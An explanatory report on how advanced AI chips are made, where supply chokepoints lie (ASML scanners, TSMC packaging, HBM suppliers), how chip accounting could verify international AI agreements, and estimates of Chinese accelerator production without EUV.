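# Will advanced chip manufacturing spread beyond today's chokepoints, and what would that mean for chip accounting?

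## How AI chips are made and how chip accounting works

An AI accelerator is a chip package built for the parallel arithmetic of training and running AI models. Examples include Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Huawei's Ascend series. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan, 2021) points out that advanced chips pass through more than 1,000 production steps in many countries. At a few of those steps, only one, two or three companies can do the work at scale. These steps are called chokepoints because losing or monitoring so few suppliers affects the whole supply of accelerators. ASML in the Netherlands is the only seller of the most advanced lithography machines. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the specialised memory. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates nearly all leading-edge processors and dominates the packaging that joins processor and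 memory.

Chokepoints in chip manufacturing matter for international agreements on AI. If governments agree to limit the training of the most powerful models, each will want to check that the others comply. Because this training requires thousands of accelerators, many treaty proposals include some form of chip accounting, which means recording how many accelerators the factories make, where they go and when their owners retire them, and checking that the totals match. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight such proposals, argues that production monitoring is feasible because manufacturing is concentrated. Monitoring may become less feasible if manufacturing spreads.

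### From design to finished wafer

Nvidia leads in accelerator design, with AMD and Broadcom behind it, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). Broadcom co-designs chips with large data-centre operators such as Google. Engineers describe the circuit in code, and design software turns that code into a layout of billions of transistors. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most of this software. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, credits the software with a multi-million-fold increase in design complexity, because engineers no longer place each logic gate by hand.

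Nvidia doesn't own a fab, a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers. It sends its layouts to a foundry, a fab that manufactures other companies' designs, and for frontier accelerators that foundry is almost always TSMC. There, each wafer goes through the same cycle dozens of times. A deposition tool lays down a thin film. Another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive resist, and a lithography scanner projects one layer of the layout onto it. A developer then washes away part of the resist, and an etching tool removes the uncovered film. Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron lead in deposition and etching, and ASML leads in lithography.

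Some of these tools are harder to replace than others. In *Introduction to AI chip making in China*, Grunewald and Phenicie (2023) reported that the Chinese toolmakers Naura and AMEC had made substantial advances in deposition and etching, but that Chinese firms were furthest from catching up in lithography.

Manufacturers sort their processes into generations, called nodes, with names such as "7 nm" and "5 nm". The names once tracked transistor size but no longer match any physical dimension. Grunewald and Phenicie compare them to "4G" and "5G" in mobile networks. A smaller number still means more transistors per square millimetre, so the same area of silicon can do more arithmetic.

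### Why the finest layers moved to EUV

The finest pattern a scanner can print in one exposure follows from a short formula, the Rayleigh criterion:

R = k₁ × λ / NA

R is the half-pitch, half the distance from one line to the next in a dense row. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics gather. The factor k₁ covers everything engineers can improve in the mask, the resist and the illumination, and for dense lines it cannot fall below 0.25.

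Immersion DUV lithography, the older method, projects 193 nm deep ultraviolet light through a film of water, which raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. At the lowest possible k₁, the half-pitch is about 36 nm, or one line every 72 nm. The densest wiring in a 7 nm-class chip has a line about every 40 nm, so a single DUV exposure cannot print it.

Chipmakers got past this limit with multi-patterning, which spreads one dense layer over several exposures. Two interleaved patterns halve the distance between lines, and four can quarter it. TSMC began volume production at 7 nm this way in 2018. But each extra pass adds deposition and etching steps, occupies expensive machines for longer, and has to line up with the previous pass to within a few nanometres. Errors also compound, so if each pass leaves 99 percent of the dies (the individual chips on the wafer) intact, four passes leave about 96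 percent, and a processor has many such layers. The share of dies that work, called the yield, largely determines the cost of a usable chip.

EUV lithography shortens the wavelength instead. At 13.5 nm and a numerical aperture of 0.33, the formula gives a floor of about 10 nm, and one exposure can replace several. The machines are very hard to build. Air and glass absorb extreme ultraviolet light, so the scanner has to work in a vacuum and steer the light with mirrors. To produce the light, a laser turns droplets of tin into plasma. TSMC introduced EUV in 2019 for a few critical layers and has since extended it to more, while DUV still prints the coarser ones.

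EUV's advantage at these nodes is largely in cost, speed and yield. A manufacturer that can tolerate more scrap and slower output can use DUV to print much smaller features than its wavelength suggests, which makes the ASML chokepoint weaker for a state that cares more about supply than profit.

### Memory, packaging and the server

Technicians test the dies on a finished wafer with electrical probes, then saw the wafer apart. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, allows one to four weeks for this stage in its *Methodology*. The working dies then need memory.

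High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and placed right beside the processor. Accelerators need it because their arithmetic units can process data far faster than ordinary memory can deliver it. For example, when a language model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, produces one word fragment for a single user, the processor has to read all 70 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes per second from its HBM, so this takes around 21 milliseconds. With a tenth of the bandwidth it would take ten times as long, and the arithmetic units would be idle for most of that time. Serving many users at once lets them share each read, but memory still limits the overall speed. A country that can make good processors but not HBM would therefore have chips that perform far below their rated speed on much AI work. SK Hynix was the largest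 HBM supplier in 2025.

Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory. In TSMC's CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) process, the processor and memory stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a slab with much denser wiring than a circuit board can carry. The H100 combines one large GPU die with five or six HBM stacks, depending on the version. Packaging has its own production lines and equipment. It also has its own losses, because when an attempt fails, the attached die and memory may have to be scrapped too.

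Packaging and HBM are produced on separate lines from the fab's, so capacity for them can run short while wafers are plentiful. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic wafers. More wafers alone would have produced few extra accelerators that year.

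The same figures help determine where to place inspectors. Most wafers at a leading-edge fab are not for these accelerators, while nearly everything on a CoWoS line is. But a fab can switch wafers from phone processors to AI chips, so counting only at the packaging line works only if there is no other line where those chips could be packaged.

The finished package goes onto a board and then into a server, which typically holds four to eight accelerators. Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet do much of the final assembly and testing for Nvidia, according to the *Business* section of its fiscal 2026 annual filing. Epoch AI assumes that a wafer leaves the fab about ten weeks before the finished accelerator is sold, and that packaging begins about eight weeks before the sale.

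### The accounting balance

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two jobs. One is to check that declared computing does what its owner claims. The other is to confirm that nobody runs large amounts of undeclared computing, whether in a hidden data centre or in a scattered collection of chips. Chip accounting serves mainly this second job. For any state and any period it comes down to a balance:

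opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements − losses = chips found in declared data centres

Suppose a state starts the year with 400,000 accelerators, makes 50,000, imports 200,000 and exports 20,000. It destroys 25,000 old ones in front of inspectors and reports 5,000 lost to fire and breakage. Inspectors should find 600,000. If they find 570,000, the state has to explain the missing 30,000. Worldwide, imports and exports cancel out, so the stock can grow only through production. Since a new accelerator may have the computing capacity of several old ones, a treaty would probably require a second ledger in H100-equivalents, a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100.

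Each term needs its own evidence. For the opening stock, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, relies on mandatory declarations. Manufacturers' and distributors' sales records from the past few years are used to check that the declarations are complete, and international inspectors could examine samples of those records. Production records may already exist in usable form. *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, a newsletter post by nacicankaya, notes that modern processors leave the fab with unique identifiers burnt into the silicon. It proposes that TSMC publish a cryptographic commitment to its list, which would take little effort. A commitment is a short fingerprint that reveals nothing about the entries but would expose any later change to them.

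The balance must also include chips that are not in a data centre. Nvidia's inventory in January 2026 included $8.8 billion of unfinished products and $8.8 billion of finished ones, valued at what they cost to make. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that the company held roughly 700,000 H200 accelerators at the end of 2025. A ledger that left out warehouses would show such stock as missing. The simplest fix is to treat declared storage as a declared location.

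The most important limit of chip accounting is that it exposes only chips that appear on one side of the equation and not the other, such as a chip that left the factory and never reached its data centre. If a hidden factory makes 30,000 accelerators and sends them to a hidden building, they appear on neither side and the totals still match. Chip accounting is therefore only as reliable as the assurance that it includes every factory.

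### Why count chips instead of searching for data centres

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue against relying on searches for data centre buildings, even though satellites can see large buildings and a big data centre draws a lot of power. They imagine a violator state willing to spend billions of dollars on evasion.

Such a state could split its chips among many sites, because developers are learning to train a single model across several data centres. For example, 100,000 H100s could sit in twenty places with 5,000 in each. A cluster of 5,000 draws about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes, and around 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Scher and Thiergart think a state could hide clusters of this size, even if splitting up the training run made it, say, 30 percent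 more expensive. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Chips also do more work per watt each year, so a cluster with the same computing power will draw less electricity and be harder to detect.

Inspectors searching for data centres would also spend much of their time in buildings without accelerators, since non-AI work accounts for more than 80 percent of data-centre power use, according to a figure Scher and Thiergart cite. Some of those buildings hold classified government networks, which no state will gladly open to inspectors. By contrast, fewer than 20 fabs make the relevant chips.

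Sales records currently seem to account for more chips than satellite photographs do. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, working from public sources, had located facilities housing 15 percent of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but could trace 15.7 million, or 78 percent, to the company that owned them. The comparison somewhat favors sales records, because Epoch looked only for large facilities, and knowing who owns a chip is not the same as knowing where it is.

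Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips through the supply chain, but they recommend searching for data centres too, and they accept that a search could work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips were a concern. They say tracking works only while no alternative way of making the chips becomes viable, and this condition is its weak point. Small data centres are hard to find, which is a good reason to count chips at the factory, but inspectors would have to look for them again if some factories escaped the count.

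### Concentration, independence and counting

Discussions of this condition often merge three separate questions: whether production is concentrated in a few firms, whether a particular state can produce accelerators without those firms, and whether anyone outside that state can count how many it makes.

AI chips can go uncounted even when their production is highly concentrated. When Scher and Thiergart wrote, they knew of no central tracking of the millions of AI chips already in existence. Production can also spread geographically while still depending on the same suppliers. Chip plants in the United States have begun production with public subsidies, but a leading-edge fab in Arizona needs ASML's scanners as much as one in Taiwan does.

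Strictly, independent supply means making accelerators without the suppliers that now form the chokepoints. In practice, independence comes in degrees. In 2023, for example, Huawei sold phones with a 7 nm-class processor made in China on foreign-made equipment. A fab like this can keep running as long as its machines and spare parts last, so refusing to sell it another scanner would not stop it quickly.

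A state could also build its whole supply chain at home and still let inspectors in, so its output is unmonitored supply only if no verifying party can count it. Combining the answers gives three cases that matter for chip accounting.

If chip manufacturing stays concentrated, today's suppliers still make nearly all accelerators, or the machines and memory needed to make them. A coalition, meaning the states and firms that apply a common set of controls or treaty rules, can then count production at a small number of sites and require governance features in the chips. Cheating remains possible. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) covers undeclared machines in secret rooms of declared fabs and the diversion of chips from storage or transit, both of which start from a known place. It proposes checks on building designs, purchases of materials and everything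 that crosses a fab's perimeter.

Under independent but inspected production, a second supply chain exists outside the coalition's control, and its owner declares the fabs and admits inspectors. The balance still works, but it has to cover more sites and include more terms. Inspectors could check that a fab stays under a production cap or makes only authorised designs, two of the options in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). The coalition loses leverage because it can no longer respond to a refusal by cutting off supply, so the count depends on the host state's continued consent.

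Independent undeclared production means that a state makes accelerators in fabs that it hides or closes to inspectors. Other countries may know that such a fab exists and still have no count of its output. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a covert fab could not make frontier AI chips today because the plant would be too large and complex, and they expect this to remain true for some years. Their argument is based on engineering difficulty rather than measurement, and it applies better to hidden fabs than to known fabs that are closed to inspectors.

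## Market data: how concentrated the supply is

Supply can be concentrated in three ways. A few companies may own the production, a few countries may host it, or factories with different owners in different countries may all need the same machine or material. A new TSMC fab in Arizona reduces concentration by location but not by owner. An Intel fab in the same state reduces both kinds of concentration, but the two fabs still need ASML's scanners.

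Ownership determines how many companies' production records inspectors must check, and location determines which governments have to let them in. Shared tools let a coalition monitor production by tracking the machines as well as the chips.

### EUV scanners

ASML makes few EUV scanners. Its *Financial performance* (2026) lists 48 sold in 2025, up from 44 in 2024. Four of the 48 were High-NA machines, whose higher numerical aperture (0.55 instead of 0.33) lets them print finer features.

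Output is now rising quickly. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that ASML sold 17 EUV scanners in the third quarter of 2026 for €4.1 billion, or about €240 million each. ASML plans to build around 65 standard (0.33 NA) machines in 2026. It intends to raise capacity by 30 percent in 2027, to about 85 machines, and may add another 30 percent in 2028, to reach about 110.

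At those rates ASML would ship about 260 standard scanners in three years. A register of 260 machines would be far easier to keep than one of millions of accelerators, but it would have to record each machine's speed as well as its location. The model due in early 2027 processes up to 260 wafers an hour, compared with 230 for the current one, so 30 percent more machines could mean up to 47 percent more capacity. ASML also sells upgrades that speed up scanners already in use.

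ASML also has few customers. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its largest customer accounted for 23.9 percent of sales in 2025, and its top two for 38 percent. heise online's *Lithography systems* lists TSMC, Intel and the three major HBM suppliers (Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron) among the buyers. By location, Taiwan accounted for 32 percent of equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, South Korea for 31 percent, China for 23 percent and the United States for 13 percent.

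China buys DUV scanners but not EUV scanners, which export restrictions rule out. Chinese fabs already make some advanced logic with DUV. ASML estimates that about 95 percent of the systems it sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and owners often resell machines they no longer need. A register that began with today's sales would therefore miss a large stock of older scanners.

### Leading-edge logic and packaging

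Epoch AI assumes that TSMC has about 90 percent of the world's capacity at 5 nm and below (between 85 and 95 percent). It bases this on analysts' estimates and cautions that the commonly cited 90 percent figure may include 7 nm capacity.

TSMC's output is easier to estimate because the company reports its revenue by node. Epoch divides that revenue by an estimated price per wafer. In the fourth quarter of 2025, $8.01 billion of 3 nm revenue at $20,000 a wafer implies about 400,000 wafers. For 5 nm, $10.08 billion at $17,500 a wafer implies another 576,000. SemiAnalysis estimated about 385,000 wafers at 3 nm for the same quarter. Over the year, Epoch's figures were 4 to 13 percent higher than SemiAnalysis's.

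Estimates of other chipmakers' output are much rougher. Other fabs made about 51,000 wafers if TSMC's 976,000 were 95 percent of the world total, and about 172,000 if they were 85 percent. The difference would be enough for 3.6 million accelerator dies in a single quarter, assuming 30 usable dies per wafer. Most of those wafers would have gone into phones and computers, and accelerator dies also need memory and packaging. Still, the estimate is too coarse for a treaty's accounts, so production figures would have to come from factory records.

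TSMC doesn't publish its CoWoS packaging capacity, so Epoch again relies on industry analysts. The analysts estimate 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, and expect 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative of comparable scale or yield.

Ownership of packaging capacity is thus highly concentrated, but packaging depends less on rare tools. The wiring on an interposer is coarse enough for older lithography machines, which may help explain how TSMC expanded CoWoS almost fivefold in two years. A competitor would not need ASML's EUV scanners, but it would still have to learn to package large chips without wasting too many of them.

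According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging limited AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, and then HBM became the tighter limit. Epoch expects logic to become a more serious constraint as designs such as Nvidia's Rubin move to 3 nm.

Inspectors could use such shortages to check declared production. Each Nvidia B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, for example, so the world's HBM output limits how many B300s anyone can have made. This limit is only informative while HBM is scarce, because if suppliers had plenty to spare, it would be far above the real number.

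### New fabs in Arizona and Texas

TSMC began volume production at its first Arizona fab in late 2024, using a 4 nm process. In October 2025, Nvidia presented the first Blackwell wafer made there, which still had to go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging. The Arizona fab adds a site in another country and a shipment across the Pacific for chip accounting to cover, but the same company keeps the records.

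Samsung and Intel could also make ownership of the supply less concentrated. Samsung makes leading-edge logic in South Korea and has been building a fab in Taylor, Texas. Intel makes chips on its most advanced process, 18A, in Arizona. If either won large accelerator orders, inspectors would need records from a second company.

Intel and Samsung, TSMC's closest competitors, will also depend on ASML's next generation of machines, and sooner than TSMC will. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel has already exposed more than a million wafers on these High-NA scanners and plans to use them for its 14A process in 2028. Samsung plans to introduce them for memory in 2028 and for logic later, while TSMC expects to wait until 2030 or 2031.

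Advanced chipmaking is also spreading to the United States more slowly than the publicity around new fabs might suggest. Taiwan and South Korea together accounted for 63 percent of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026, almost five times the American share. Quarterly sales are uneven, but if this pattern continues, new scanners will add much more capacity in East Asia than in the United States.

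### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is the most expensive part of an accelerator. Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of component spending rose from 52 percent at the start of 2024 to 63 percent at the end of 2025, across chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The table below shows Counterpoint Research's estimates of each supplier's share of HBM sales. The last column adds the Herfindahl index, a standard measure of market concentration.

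| Quarter | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 | 64% | 15% | 21% | 4,762 |
| Q3 2025 | 56% | 23% | 21% | 4,106 |
| Q4 2025 | 57% | 22% | 21% | 4,174 |
| Q1 2026 | 58% | 21% | 21% | 4,246 |
| Q2 2026 | 50% | 33% | 18% | 3,913 |

To calculate the index, square each company's percentage share and add the results:

50² + 33² + 18² = 2,500 + 1,089 + 324 = 3,913

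The latest shares add up to 101% because of rounding. Rescaled to 100%, they give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of about 3,836. A monopoly would score 10,000, and three companies with equal shares would score 3,333. US competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

The index fell by 849 points in a year, mainly because Samsung took sales from SK Hynix. No new company entered the market, so inspectors would have had the same three suppliers to monitor. SemiMedia's *Samsung set to capture over 30% of HBM market share in 2025* (2025) gave different estimates for the second quarter of 2025. It cited Counterpoint's figures of 62, 17 and 21 percent for the three suppliers' shares, which would put the index at 4,574 instead of 4,762.

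The concentration index is much higher when suppliers are grouped by country. SK Hynix and Samsung both make their HBM in South Korea and together have 83 percent of sales. If Micron's 18 percent is assigned to one other country, the index is 83² + 18², or 7,213. A war or an export ban affecting South Korea could remove most of the world's supply, even though no single company has more than half of it.

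Memory depends less on EUV than leading-edge logic does. SK Hynix and Samsung use EUV for some layers of the memory dies in HBM3E, the generation that made up most HBM sales in mid-2026. Micron made its HBM3E dies with DUV multi-patterning instead. Denying a country EUV scanners therefore doesn't by itself prevent it from making HBM3E.

The index's most serious omission is the time it would take to replace a supplier. Before accepting a supplier's memory, an accelerator designer tests it for speed, heat and reliability, which is called qualification. Even Samsung, with decades of experience in memory, struggled to qualify. TweakTown's *SK hynix beats Samsung as the world's biggest memory chip supplier* (2025) quotes a Counterpoint analyst who considered passing Nvidia's quality tests critical to Samsung regaining its lost share. Samsung announced its 12-layer HBM3E in February 2024 and reportedly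 passed those tests about 19 months later, in September 2025.

Suppose a supplier with half the HBM market stopped producing and nobody else had spare capacity. The world would lose three-quarters of a year's output if a replacement took 18 months to qualify, but only one-eighth if it took three months. The Herfindahl index is the same in both cases. Samsung's 19 months are a single case, and a company that had never made HBM would probably need longer, since it would also have to develop the product and build production lines.

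Another problem is that Counterpoint measures sales by revenue. ICTbusiness' *AI Demand Reshapes DRAM Rankings in 2Q26* (2026) reports that HBM3E prices had fallen over the year while HBM4, the next generation, was delayed. Prices can differ widely between generations. If one company's stacks cost twice as much as everyone else's, it could have half the revenue while making a third of the stacks. Chip accounting would need the number of stacks and their capacity.

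The HBM shares also leave out companies that might enter the market. The chips in an HBM stack are a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, so DRAM manufacturers are the most likely entrants. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) gives Counterpoint's shares of the larger DRAM market: 38 percent for Samsung, 29 percent for SK Hynix, 21 percent for Micron and 9 percent for China's CXMT. CXMT had 4 percent in the second quarter of 2025. A company that sells ordinary DRAM already has factories and engineers to start from, though that doesn't prove it can make good HBM.

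### Optics, photoresist, mask inspection and software

ASML buys all its lenses, mirrors and other critical optics from a single supplier, the German company Carl Zeiss SMT, whose capacity limits how many scanners ASML can build. ASML warns investors that it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss ended the relationship or couldn't produce optics for a prolonged period. Any country that wants to build its own EUV scanners must therefore match Zeiss as well as ASML. Inspectors could compare Zeiss's deliveries with ASML's declared output, which would make it harder to hide a scanner.

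Most EUV photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer, comes from Japanese companies, including JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu Chemical. A scanner can work for decades, but a fab uses up resist continually and can't store it indefinitely, so losing the resist supply would disrupt production much sooner than losing the supply of new scanners. In 2019 Japan tightened export licensing on EUV photoresist for South Korea, and Samsung reportedly turned to a Belgian plant, but JSR partly owned it, so Samsung still depended on a Japanese company.

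Fabs also need to inspect their masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer, because a defect in a mask can appear on every chip it prints. Japan's Lasertec is the only seller of machines that inspect patterned EUV masks using EUV light. Chipmakers can use electron beams or longer-wavelength light instead, but those methods are slower or miss some defects. Losing Lasertec's machines would probably lower yields without halting production.

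Design software is a weaker chokepoint for counting chips. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens can refuse updates and support, but an installed copy may keep working, and a fab can make any number of chips from one finished design. Software licences could help show who is designing accelerators, but not how many a fab makes.

### How long the concentration might last

Orders and demand forecasts suggest that much of the capacity added over the next few years will belong to the companies that already lead. ASML's customers expect demand for their own products to exceed supply through at least 2028. They are already ordering scanners for that year, and some have expressed interest in scanners for 2029 and 2030. Epoch AI expects the HBM shortage to continue through 2027 and notes that major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the EUV scanners to equip them.

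But shortages also help new suppliers, because a buyer who can't get HBM from the three main suppliers has more reason to accept a worse product from a fourth. High prices and full order books reflect how much buyers depend on today's suppliers, but they can't be used to predict how quickly engineers elsewhere will solve their technical problems.

Market shares also leave out chips that are never sold. A state might make accelerators for its own use, at a loss, and report no sales. Its output could matter for a treaty even if it were a tiny share of world production. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. One percent of that would be about 200,000 chips, enough for two clusters of 100,000.

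## Production estimates: advanced logic chips made in China without EUV

China already makes too many accelerators for a chip-counting treaty to ignore. Huawei shipped 572,000 in the first half of 2026, according to figures from the market-research firm IDC cited by Baptista and Pan in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Huawei designs these chips, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, fabricates most of the new ones. SMIC has no EUV scanners, so its output is the best available measure of how far production can get without them. But estimates of SMIC's output differ by a factor of two or more, and until recently many of Huawei's chips contained dies from TSMC.

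### Printing 7 nm-class chips with DUV

SMIC uses imported immersion DUV scanners. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report, that ASML's NXT:1980 model can make 7 nm-class logic and that export rules still allowed it into China, including some SMIC sites. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits about 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to increase density by only 20 percent.

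SMIC uses multi-patterning to get past the single-exposure limit of DUV. Two interleaved patterns are enough for the densest 7 nm-class wiring, but wiring with less than 36 nm from one line to the next needs more. If a chip has ten layers that each need one pass through an EUV scanner or three through a DUV scanner, a fab using DUV makes 30 passes per wafer for those layers instead of ten. Immersion DUV scanners work faster than EUV scanners, which recovers part of the lost time.

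Fabs can save exposures with self-aligned patterning. They print a set of lines, coat the sides of each line with a thin film, and remove the original lines, so that the remaining film forms twice as many. Doing this twice gives four times as many. The method replaces some scanner time with deposition and etching, though the fab still needs further exposures to cut the lines into separate wires. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reports that the Chinese memory maker CXMT claims to print features with a half-pitch of 11.95 nm using quadruple patterning. But memory is easier to pattern this way than logic because its layout is more regular.

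Alignment is harder to improve without better scanners. According to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, the best scanners ASML may sell to China align to within 1.5 nm, while ASML's newest machines achieve less than 1 nm. If lines 20 nm wide with 20 nm gaps are printed as two interleaved sets, and the second set lands 1.5 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 18.5 and 21.5 nm. If the scanner aligns both sets to an earlier layer and each is independently off by about 1.5 nm, the typical error between them is √2 × 1.5, or about 2.1 nm. Narrower gaps make short circuits more likely, and uneven gaps cause differences between wires that should behave identically.

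### What yield does to output

A simple formula links yield to defects:

Y = exp(−A × D)

Y is the yield, A is the area of the die in square centimetres, and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre. The formula assumes that defects land at random, so a die twice as large has twice as many defects on average and is much less likely to have none.

As an illustration, take a die of 6 cm² and 0.2 defects per cm². The average die has 1.2 defects, and about 30 percent of dies work. A wafer holds about 90 dies of this size. At 10,000 wafers a month, a fab would make

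10,000 × 12 × 90 × 0.301 ≈ 3.25 million good dies a year

That is enough for about 1.6 million accelerators with two dies each, before accounting for packaging losses and memory limits. If engineers halved the defect density to 0.1, the yield would rise to 55 percent and the same fab would make 5.9 million good dies, enough for almost 3 million accelerators. Output would rise by 82 percent with no new scanners, so production estimates based only on tool counts can be badly wrong.

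These round numbers are close to what analysts assume. Epoch AI considers a case where 70 percent of the dies for Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone processor work. At 1.37 cm² per die, that implies about 0.26 defects per cm². The table uses this density and half of it for larger dies.

| Die | Area | Yield at 0.26 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 (phone) | 1.37 cm² | 70% | 84% |
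| Ascend 950 | about 4 cm² | 35% | 59% |
| Ascend 910C | about 6.65 cm² | 18% | 42% |
| Near the largest printable size | 8 cm² | 12% | 35% |

Published yield figures are weak evidence of process quality unless the die size is also known. MForum.ru's *Китай нарастит производство передовых чипов в 5 раз за 2 года?* (2026) repeats a rumour of 30 percent for SMIC's 7 nm process, and a press report reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki gives an expected yield of about 30 percent at 5 nm. Neither gives the die size. A 30 percent yield would mean 0.88 defects per cm² on a phone chip, which is a very poor process, but 0.18 on a 910C die, which is better than Epoch's example.

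The formula also helps explain why Huawei switched to smaller dies. Its 2025 flagship, the Ascend 910C, joined two dies of about 6.65 cm² each, while the 2026 model, the Ascend 950, joins two of about 4 cm² each. At 0.26 defects per cm², a wafer yields about 14 working dies of the larger size and 50 of the smaller. Epoch AI thinks this is the likely reason for the change. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* likewise argues that smaller dies, joined by advanced packaging, could give Chinese firms reasonable yields.

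For large dies, real yields may be somewhat higher than the formula predicts. Defects tend to cluster, which leaves more dies untouched, and designers can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the chip.

### How many wafers China can process

TSMC reports its revenue by node, but SMIC's accounts don't show how many 7 nm-class wafers it makes. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, but that figure includes its older processes. Revenue rose again in the third quarter, to $3.19 billion. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) quotes SMIC's co-chief executive attributing the unexpected strength to AI-related products such as power-management, specialty memory and controller chips. SMIC's record revenue is therefore weak evidence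 of how many accelerators it makes.

Patel and colleagues, who track tool purchases and new fab construction, estimate SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They call these figures conservative. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei, citing unnamed industry sources, gave a much lower number. According to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026), Nikkei found that China as a whole was making fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers in February 2026 and aimed for 100,000 within one to two years.

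Part of this gap may arise because the two estimates measure different things. Patel and colleagues estimate how many wafers the installed machines could process, while Nikkei's sources described actual output, and a new production line can take many months to reach full output. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* gives a third range, 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025, but it covers everything at 22 nm and below. If that range is right, SMIC could hardly have had 45,000 a month at 7 nm alone.

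The longer-term targets are even less certain. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) describes a goal of adding another 500,000 wafers of capacity by 2030, whereas Tom's Hardware describes a total of 500,000 a month. Anonymous sources attribute both targets to China, and neither is a forecast based on tools already ordered.

Sources also disagree about who makes 7 nm-class chips. James calls SMIC China's only 7 nm-class foundry. heise online describes a second, Hua Hong, which has reportedly begun production but will probably make only small volumes by the end of the year. Huawei is also equipping fabs, which Patel and colleagues think could together exceed SMIC's capacity. Tom's Hardware says their ownership is unclear.

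Even the lowest capacity estimate, 20,000 wafers a month, leaves room for many accelerators. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026, which need 2.14 million dies, or about 2.7 million if packaging ruins a fifth of them. At 50 good dies per wafer, making 2.7 million dies takes around 4,500 wafers a month, less than a quarter of that capacity. Phone processors could easily use more wafers than the accelerators. Epoch says only that Huawei's phones ship in the tens of millions, but 30 million processors a year would use about 7,800 wafers a month at the yield in Epoch's example.

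Other designers need the remaining SMIC capacity, so *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. For Huawei alone, memory is the tighter limit. The government could also redirect capacity now used for Huawei's phone chips. Patel and colleagues note that Chinese phone makers such as Xiaomi and Oppo can still buy processors from TSMC, so Huawei could give up some of its phone production without leaving the country short of phones.

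### How many accelerators Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's output for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips. The US Department of Commerce gave the low figure in June 2025 as an estimate for China as a whole. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, considers it alongside reports from people familiar with Huawei's plans and builds a median and an aggressive scenario. Patel and colleagues count dies from SMIC and TSMC, then check how many the available memory could support. Epoch AI estimates how many chips could be made with the memory from each source. IDC counts shipments within China.

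| Estimate | Basis | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Commerce | Official statement | 200,000 | n/a |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans | Press interviews | 300,000–400,000 | n/a |
| McGuire | Median and aggressive scenarios | 400,000 / 800,000 | 1 million / 2 million |
| Patel and colleagues | Dies and memory stocks | 805,000 | under 1 million without more foreign memory |
| Epoch AI | Memory supply, source by source | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
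| IDC | Shipments, first half only | over 300,000 | 572,000 |

The Department of Commerce's estimate of Chinese production in 2025 looks too low. By IDC's count, Huawei alone shipped more than that in the first six months of the year. One possible explanation is that officials were estimating what Chinese fabs could make, while the shipments included chips with dies from TSMC.

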